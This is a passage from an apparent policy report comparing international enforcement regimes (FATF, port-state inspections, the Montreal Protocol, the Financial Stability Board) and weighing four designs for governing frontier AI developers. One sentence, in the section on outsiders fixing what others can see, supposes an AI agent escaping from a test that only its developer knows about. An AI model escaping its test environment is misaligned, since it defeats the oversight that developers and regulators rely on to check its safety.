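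#### Box-ticking and double standards

A government can pass a law against money laundering much faster than it can train people to enforce it. FATF's president, Giles Thomson, said evaluators had rated 84% of the outcomes they assessed in the least developed countries as having low effectiveness, according to The Tribune's *FATF removes Bulgaria, Côte d'Ivoire, DR Congo, Monaco from Grey List*. Lagarda and Verastegui cite other researchers who think listing traps poor countries in superficial compliance, and say their own results don't show whether crime fell. FATF (2025) says the current round of evaluations gives more weight to results. A state under similar pressure over AI could pass a model-testing law without hiring anyone to do the testing.

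The complaint about double standards is also fairly strong. The political scientists Michael Findley, Daniel Nielson and Jason Sharman posed as customers who wanted anonymity and emailed more than 3,700 firms that set up companies for clients. Nearly half the replies didn't ask for proper identification. Firms in tax havens followed the identification rules better than those in rich countries, including the United States, which had helped write them.

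FATF has listed some of its own members, including Turkey in 2021 and South Africa in 2023. But it has never put the United States on the grey list, even though its evaluators gave the country the lowest possible rating in 2016 for knowing who really owns companies. FATF adopted a new report on the United States in October 2026, for publication in December. FATF now concentrates on members, rich countries and large financial centres when choosing whom to list, and it has agreed to tailor its assessments for countries with few resources, according to The Tribune's *FATF countries agree on global action against evolving financial crime threats* (2026). These changes answer part of the complaint, though most countries still have no vote on the rules.

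### Ships and the ports that inspect them

A ship follows the law of the country whose flag it flies, and its owner can choose from many countries. Sailors use the term "flags of convenience" for the flags of countries that register almost anybody's ships and leave the owners largely alone. In March 1978 the *Amoco Cadiz*, a tanker registered in Liberia, broke up off Brittany and spilled more than 220,000 tonnes of oil. The oil damaged French beaches, although Liberia was responsible for the ship's safety standards.

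In 1982, 14 European maritime authorities agreed in Paris to inspect foreign ships in their ports to common standards, an arrangement other regions later copied. Inspectors check the equipment and the crew's conditions on board, and can detain a ship until its owner repairs serious faults. The authorities share the results, so a ship can't escape its record by sailing to another country, and they can ban ships with the worst records from all their ports. Inspectors are no more lenient with a ship whose flag state never joined the relevant safety treaty.

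Inspectors in the Paris group detained ships in about 9% of inspections around 2000 and about 4% in 2023. They now concentrate on riskier ships, which should push the rate up, so the improvement may be larger than it looks. But the rate may also have fallen partly because some owners moved their worst ships to other regions. Cyprus and Malta, once on the group's blacklist of flags, had cleaned up their registers by the mid-2000s, though their wish to join the EU may also have been a reason.

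Flags of convenience have survived port inspections. Liberia, Panama and the Marshall Islands together register more than 40% of the world's shipping by tonnage. Owners still want low taxes and the freedom to hire cheap crews, which inspections don't take away. But inspections do make it expensive to run an unsafe ship, because a ship earns nothing while it is detained.

Port inspections fail when a ship can go elsewhere. Since 2022, hundreds of ageing tankers have carried Russian oil in defiance of Western sanctions, some under the flags of countries such as Gabon and Cameroon and some under false ones. They mostly avoid ports in countries with strict inspectors but still sail past those countries' coasts. A developer with no customers or machines in D is in a similar position.

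### The Montreal Protocol

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 restricts chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, such as the CFCs once common in fridges and aerosols. It is a central treaty, but each member applied its trade restrictions at its own border. From 1990, members had to stop importing the controlled chemicals from non-members. Later, they also had to stop exporting the chemicals to non-members and stop buying non-members' fridges and air conditioners that contained them. A non-member could avoid the restrictions by showing that it followed the treaty's rules.

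Scott Barrett, an economist at Columbia University, argues that these restrictions made joining the better choice. Without them, a country could have kept selling CFCs while others paid for new chemicals, because everyone benefits from the ozone layer.

A hypothetical country illustrates the effect. Giving up CFCs would cost it $4 million, and its foreign trade in the affected goods is worth $10 million. Members and non-members do not trade these goods with each other. If members account for half of the country's trade, joining costs it $9 million ($4 million plus $5 million of lost trade) and staying out costs $5 million. If they account for 90%, joining costs $5 million and staying out costs $9 million. Joining costs less than staying out once members account for more than 70% of its trade.

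The protocol could take effect only once countries responsible for at least two-thirds of world consumption had joined, which made membership more likely to pass such a point. The threat was also believable, because a member that blocked cheap foreign CFCs protected its own manufacturers, who had paid to switch to substitutes.

South Korea fits Barrett's argument well. It expanded its CFC production at first, then joined the Montreal Protocol in 1992, when its fridge and car exporters had a lot to lose. Taiwan couldn't join because it isn't in the UN, but it followed the rules to protect its exports. By 2009 every UN member state had joined.

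Money explains some of the other cases better. China and India stayed out until members agreed in 1990 to pay developing countries' costs through a fund. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. The United States expected to prevent so many skin cancers that cutting CFCs would have been worth the cost even if it had acted alone, and DuPont, the largest producer, had substitutes to sell. Members rarely had to use the trade restrictions, so nobody can measure their effect separately. The restrictions probably mattered most to exporters like South Korea, while the fund probably mattered most to poorer countries.

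Members can also detect some violations by sampling the air. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one CFC were rising, although production should have stopped by 2010. Data from monitoring stations in South Korea and Japan showed that much of the increase came from eastern China. The Chinese government cracked down, and emissions fell again.

### The Financial Stability Board

After the 2008 financial crisis, the G20 set up the Financial Stability Board to coordinate financial regulators. Its charter creates no legal obligations. Members promise to adopt its standards and to let other members review how they have done so, and the board publishes the reviews. Mark Carney, who now wants a similar board for technology, chaired it from 2011 to 2018.

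The board has achieved a fair amount among its members. Each year it lists the banks whose failure would do the most damage worldwide, and national regulators make those banks hold extra capital. In 2015 it also agreed how much debt these banks should issue on terms that make investors, rather than taxpayers, bear the losses if a bank collapses. The main financial centres put this standard into their own rules.

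These promises are weaker in an emergency. When Credit Suisse, one of the listed banks, was collapsing in March 2023, the Swiss government set aside the plan that regulators had prepared under the board's standards and arranged a state-backed takeover by UBS. A bad review can also have little effect on powerful members. In 2014 the Basel Committee, a related group of bank supervisors, judged the EU "materially non-compliant" with the committee's capital rules, and the EU faced no penalty.

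The board has had less success with outsiders. In 2011 it named Libya and Venezuela as uncooperative over sharing information between regulators, but it could not impose penalties of its own, and both countries had much bigger problems at the time.

### When pressure on outsiders works

| | What outsiders needed | Who controlled it | How breaches came to light | Why members enforced the rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
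| Bruges | German trade, including grain | The Hanse towns | Merchants complained | Safer trade and privileges; fear of expulsion |
| Money laundering | International payments | A few large banks and their regulators | Evaluations, years apart | Banks feared fines |
| Shipping | Busy ports | Neighbouring port states | Inspectors boarded ships | Fewer oil spills, without losing trade to laxer ports |
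| Ozone | Markets for chemicals and appliances | Most industrial countries | Trade records and air samples | Protection for their own manufacturers |
| Financial Stability Board | Little that the board could withhold | Nobody in particular | Peer reviews | Fear of another crisis, but not of penalties |

Having something that outsiders need seems to matter most. The Financial Stability Board can publish a bad review, but it has nothing to withhold afterwards. Having few suppliers helps because each extra one might defect, as Kampen did. There are many ports, but neighbouring ports with common standards can act almost like a single supplier, at least for a ship that has to unload in Europe.

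Outsiders also tend to fix what others can see. FATF's evaluators can read a law more easily than they can find laundered money, and FATF has been better at getting laws passed than at showing that crime has fallen. In AI, advanced chips would meet the conditions that outsiders need the product and few suppliers sell it, but a developer may be the only one who knows that its agent escaped from a test.

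Opposition from great powers can outweigh all of this. The United States supported FATF, the Montreal Protocol and the Financial Stability Board, and it runs its own port inspections. In 2012 the EU tried to make foreign airlines pay for their emissions on entire flights to and from Europe. The airlines needed European airports, the EU controlled them, and anyone could see which planes had landed. But China barred its airlines from taking part without permission, and Congress moved to let the US government forbid American airlines to comply. That November the EU suspended the charge for intercontinental flights.

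## Does central or dispersed authority suit AI developers better?

After the EU suspended its emissions charge on intercontinental flights, members of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN's aviation agency, agreed in 2016 on a worldwide scheme. Airlines pay to offset only the growth in their emissions, and countries' participation is voluntary until 2027. Far more countries accepted this scheme than the EU's charge, but it was much milder. Governments designing a forum for AI developers may also have to choose between stricter rules and wider acceptance.

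### Six considerations

Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020), in *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?*, used the history of trade, environmental and other agreements to assess the idea of a single world institution for AI. They treat centralisation as a matter of degree. For example, the World Trade Organization (WTO) oversees most trade rules, while hundreds of separate treaties cover the environment.

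Political power is one argument for a central body. The WTO is so influential that negotiators of environmental treaties avoid trade restrictions for fear of breaking its rules. Separate bodies can also work against each other. The ozone treaty encouraged manufacturers to replace CFCs with HFCs, which are powerful greenhouse gases, and its members did not agree to phase down HFCs until 2016.

A central body is also more efficient and easier to take part in. Each additional forum needs its own staff, meetings and reports, and poorer governments and campaign groups can't afford to attend every forum. Separate AI bodies would also compete for the same few technical experts.

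Two arguments against centralisation are that it is slow and brittle. The Kyoto Protocol on climate change took three years to negotiate and another eight to take effect. In 1947, 19 countries took eight months to agree tariff cuts of 26%, while the 125 parties to the trade round that began in 1986 took 91 months to agree cuts of 38%. A central body can also be hard to reform once it exists, and if it failed publicly, it could discredit better proposals that came later.

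A central body also faces a trade-off between having many members and having strict rules. Negotiators left most legal obligations out of the 2015 Paris climate agreement so that the American president could join without the Senate's approval, but the United States has since withdrawn twice.

Forum shopping, or choosing whichever body suits you best, can help or hurt. Rich countries moved talks on intellectual property from one UN body to another and then to the WTO, over developing countries' protests. But campaigners against landmines also left a slow UN forum and got a treaty banning the weapons.

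Coordination could also favour either central or dispersed authority. The WTO keeps trade policy fairly consistent, but it grew out of separate agreements that came together over decades. Cihon and colleagues concluded that design details matter more than centralisation itself, and that a bad central body could be worse than none.

### When the reluctant party is a company

The framework is mainly about whether states take part. A developer can't join or refuse to join a treaty, and it has to obey any state that can enforce its laws against it. The number of member states is therefore a poor measure of how much of the industry a treaty covers. A treaty among 150 countries that have no frontier developer could cover less of it than an American statute.

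States also tend to promise more for themselves than for companies. Chesterman points out that in the UN's 2024 Global Digital Compact, governments committed to making their digital laws comply with international law but only "call[ed] on" technology companies to respect human rights.

Some of the six considerations apply differently to a company. A large developer can afford to attend twenty fora, so cost matters less than it does for a poor country. Forum shopping matters more, because a developer can move its computers to another jurisdiction as well as choose which fora to attend. In 2020, Cihon and colleagues observed that leading AI firms had joined an expert group at the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, but didn't seem to give UN meetings the same priority. By 2026 the UN could attract them too, at least to the Security Council.

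Slow negotiations are probably a bigger problem than before, because in frontier AI a few states have much more at stake than the rest and companies know much more than governments. According to the same paper, either condition tends to prolong negotiations over a new technology.

### A strict rule for some or a mild rule for all

An illustrative example shows how breadth and depth can pull in opposite directions. Suppose that risk is proportional to the computing power used for frontier AI. A strict rule cuts risk by 80% but covers only half of that computing. A mild rule cuts it by 30% and covers everything:

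strict rule: 0.80 × 0.50 = 40%

mild rule: 0.30 × 1.00 = 30%

The strict rule does better. But now suppose that developers move some of their work to escape it, and its coverage falls by 15 percentage points:

strict rule after the move: 0.80 × 0.35 = 28%

The mild rule is now slightly better. The two rules are equally good when the strict rule covers 37.5% of computing, so a shift of only 12.5 points cancels the strict rule's advantage.

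Relocation could weaken the strict rule more than this, because the most careless developers may be the first to leave. If the 15 points of computing that moved accounted for 25 points of the risk, the rule's effect would fall to 20%. But developers may not escape the rule just by moving their machines, because a strict state can write it to cover any developer with its headquarters or customers there, wherever the data centres are.

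Governments could also combine the two rules. If every country adopted the mild rule and the strict countries added their own, the total reduction would be 55% before the move (0.80 × 0.50 + 0.30 × 0.50) and 47.5% after it. Cihon and colleagues similarly suggest that a critical mass of committed states might get the best of both. The combination works only if strict countries don't use the mild rule as an excuse to relax their own.

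### Four designs

#### Certifying countries

Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, proposed an International AI Organization that would certify countries rather than companies. It would work roughly like this:

1. The organisation and national regulators agree on minimum standards.
2. Each country puts the standards into its own law. In one version, it licenses developers, large data centres, and models trained with more than 10²⁴ operations, a hundredth of California's threshold. Developers describe each model before they train it, and data centres may not rent chips to unlicensed developers.
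3. The organisation checks the law and whether officials can enforce it, much as FATF does for money laundering.
4. Certified countries refuse to import products that rely on AI from uncertified ones. They can also refuse to export chips to them.

The organisation could make imposing these trade limits a condition of certification. Treaty members would normally rather let others bear the cost of punishing a cheat, but under this rule a member that didn't punish the cheat would risk its own certificate. The whole arrangement could still collapse if one or two large markets left.

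Aviation already has something similar. American officials judge whether other countries supervise their airlines to ICAO standards, and can bar airlines from countries that don't. But it's much easier to stop an aircraft than software, and a customs officer can't readily tell which model helped to design a product. The trade limits could also lead to a complaint at the WTO. In the proposal's favour, Trager and colleagues cite evidence that treaties enforced through trade or finance are the most likely to achieve their aims.

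The proposal covers only civilian AI, so a government could take a developer's project out of the scheme by putting it under military or intelligence control.

#### A central agency with inspectors

A central agency would send its own staff into developers' offices and data centres. Each member country would pass a law letting the inspectors in, as with chemical plants. These inspections would give other countries the most direct evidence of what a developer was doing.

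It would also give foreigners the most direct view of the developer's secrets. Trager and colleagues think that international inspection of the most advanced firms would probably spread those firms' techniques. They cite research suggesting that some states used the IAEA to learn about nuclear technology. This is partly why they would leave inspections to national regulators.

The 20 governments that called for a new institution in September haven't chosen between these designs.

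#### Canada's technology stability board

Mark Carney, Canada's prime minister, said in September 2026 that a "technology stability board" modelled on the Financial Stability Board (FSB) would make sense, according to CityNews' *As the debate over AI's safety rages on around the world* (2026). Evan Solomon, his AI minister, discussed the idea with other G7 ministers later that month. Solomon said the board would evaluate models before their release, according to Narcity's *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization*.

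On 3 December Solomon told reporters that Canada thought "we need to set something up very quickly". Global News (2026) reported that he didn't answer directly when asked whether the board was definitely going ahead, so the board still seems to be only a proposal.

The model Canada chose doesn't fit AI developers very well. The FSB (2026) can leave inspecting banks to its national authorities, which come from 24 countries and jurisdictions, because they already have the power to enter a bank, demand its records and restrict its business. Few countries have an authority with similar powers over AI developers. Andrew Bailey, the FSB's chair, wrote to G20 finance officials that many jurisdictions don't have "the protocols in place" to manage the release of frontier models, according to Hindustan Times' *G20 Warned Of Growing Threat to Financial Stability*.

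A board that tested models itself would need powers that the FSB has never had. If it lacked them, developers would take part by agreement, as they do with AISI.

#### Mutual recognition

National testing institutes could instead accept each other's results, much as China recognises foreign flight crew licences if the issuing country's requirements meet ICAO's minimum standards. The NYU Center on International Cooperation's *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance 2026* (2026) proposes two steps in this direction: a global framework for evaluating frontier models and a mechanism to make national rules compatible.

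For developers, the attraction is fewer tests. Take the invented company with the €50 billion model, and suppose that each evaluation carries an independent 1% risk of a leak that destroys the model's value. If 20 countries each insist on their own test, the chance of at least one leak is:

1 − 0.99²⁰ ≈ 18%

The expected cost is about €9.1 billion, far more than the €1.8 billion a year that the 20 markets are worth to the company. One shared test has an expected cost of €0.5 billion, which the company might accept.

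But the company has no reason to take even one test unless some of those countries require it. It would also look for the most lenient institute, as shipowners look for countries with lenient rules to register their ships. Members would need a common minimum standard and the right to reject another institute's poor work.

### How the designs handle three kinds of developer

| | Willing developer, willing home state | Unwilling developer, willing home state | Developer shielded by its home state |
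|---|---|---|---|
| Certification | Developer gets a national licence | Home state forces it to comply | Developer may lose certified markets and chip supplies |
| Central inspectors | Inspectors enter, with some risk of leaks | Home state's courts let them in | Inspectors can't enter |
| Stability board | Developer takes part by agreement | Depends on the home regulator's powers | Board can only criticise |
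| Mutual recognition | One test replaces several | Works if the home state requires a test | No test unless the home state allows it |

A willing developer in a willing state would take part under any of these designs, so speed and secrecy matter more than penalties. Mutual recognition looks best in this case because several countries already have testing institutes, and some of them run joint tests. According to CityNews, European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen has said she wants to work with Canada, Britain and others on evaluating models, which could be a start.

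If a developer refuses to take part but its state wants it to, compelling it is mostly a matter for that state, which has the courts and the police. An international body can still help a government that hesitates. Suppose state A wants to license a developer that threatens to move to state E, which has no rules. Under certification, A can reply that products relying on AI from E can't enter certified markets and that E may not be able to import chips. A stability board could only advise A to stand firm.

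Certification could also help a government that has an AI developer in its jurisdiction but no technical staff. Trager and colleagues suggest that the organisation could monitor companies for such states, leaving the states to impose any penalties.

A developer shielded by its home state is much harder to deal with. Central inspectors would need that state's permission to enter. The shielding government might even be a member of a stability board, and if the board worked by consensus, that government could weaken the criticism.

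Certification is the only one of the four with a built-in penalty, but the penalty falls on a whole country. It could work well against a small state that sheltered one developer. If the United States were uncertified, members would have to block products from much of the world's software industry, including tools their own businesses depend on. They might certify the United States regardless of its oversight, much as FATF has never put it on the grey list. China would be easier to exclude, but it already has trouble buying the best chips, so the threat to withhold them would add little.

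### Objections and replies

Industry capture is a risk in both central and dispersed systems. A single body gives lobbyists a single target, and Cihon and colleagues mention undue corporate influence on the World Health Organization during the 2009 flu pandemic. But they add that when there are many forums, powerful actors are better able than others to send people to all of them.

Many already suspect that the leading AI developers' proposals would protect their own position. When Dario Amodei asked for looser competition law, Aidan Gomez, the head of the Canadian developer Cohere, accused a few Silicon Valley companies of trying to "pull up the ladder behind them". France's finance minister, Roland Lescure, said that a slowdown would keep the leaders in first place. CityNews reported both remarks. Gomez runs a competitor, so he has his own interests to defend. Two of the people who wrote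 the certification proposal worked for Microsoft at the time, although they didn't necessarily speak for the company.

Voting rules can reduce the danger of companies dominating a safety body. The Forest Stewardship Council, which certifies timber, gives equal voting power to environmental, social and economic groups, so businesses can't outvote everyone else. An AI body could copy this, but it would also need its own technical staff so that the other groups wouldn't have to rely on the companies' evidence.

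Poorer states have good reason to object to most of these designs. A board with the FSB's membership, for example, would exclude most of the countries that already belong to none of the main AI initiatives. That is unfair, and it could also weaken enforcement, because a government with no say in the rules has less reason to turn away a developer trying to escape them.

Certification could make things worse by cutting off countries that can't afford a regulator. Trager and colleagues propose giving these countries practical help. For example, after ICAO audited Kyrgyzstan in 2016, ICAO staff and experts from four countries trained people there to fix a serious safety problem. Because such help doesn't give countries a say in writing the standards, Trager and colleagues would also give states without frontier developers places on the board.

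A central body could concentrate too much power. If it decided who may train advanced models, governments would compete to control it. Cihon and colleagues suggest that the IMF and the World Bank may simply have given American power an institutional form. Members could limit the danger by leaving licensing to national regulators and making the body's mandate expire unless they renew it.

But the private power that Chesterman describes would stay concentrated even if public authority were dispersed. The leading developers might have more freedom under twenty weak regulators than under one strong one.

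Delay is a serious objection to anything that needs a new treaty. The certification proposal appeared shortly before the Bletchley summit and called for agreement on the organisation's structure within six months of a global summit. Four summits have passed without such an agreement. At a 2026 meeting in Geneva, one speaker called agreement among the UN's 193 members "almost impossible", according to Tech Policy Press' *Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI*. A treaty that took as long as the Kyoto Protocol would take effect in 2038 if talks began in January 2027.

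A small group could move faster, as the 19 countries did on tariffs in 1947, and it wouldn't necessarily need a treaty. Governments set up the Organization for Security and Cooperation in Europe, which monitors elections, without one. A crisis can also speed things up, and Chesterman thinks major changes to international institutions require one. He notes that the UN would not have existed without the Second World War. The break-ins of 2026 were nothing like a war, but they got Canada and others to start talking about new institutions.

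The real obstacle may be geopolitical rather than structural, a possibility Cihon and colleagues raise. They warn that building a central body could use up scarce political attention, and note that states with a technological lead have broadly opposed a ban on autonomous weapons and a convention on cyberwarfare. The American position on AI fits that pattern.

One reply is that a well-designed institution can change what a government gains by refusing, as certification is meant to do through trade. Trager and colleagues also argue that the permanent members of the Security Council share an interest in preventing catastrophes and in keeping dangerous abilities away from smaller groups. But they admit that these countries' interests differ more over AI than over aviation or nuclear power.

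The American position can also change, although Trump will remain president until January 2029. Until it changes, none of the four designs is likely to force an American developer to open its models against the US government's wishes.

The geopolitical objection is much weaker for a developer like Mistral. Its home state, France, has pushed for the Security Council to take up AI safety, and the EU can demand access to Mistral's models under the AI Act without waiting for a new institution.
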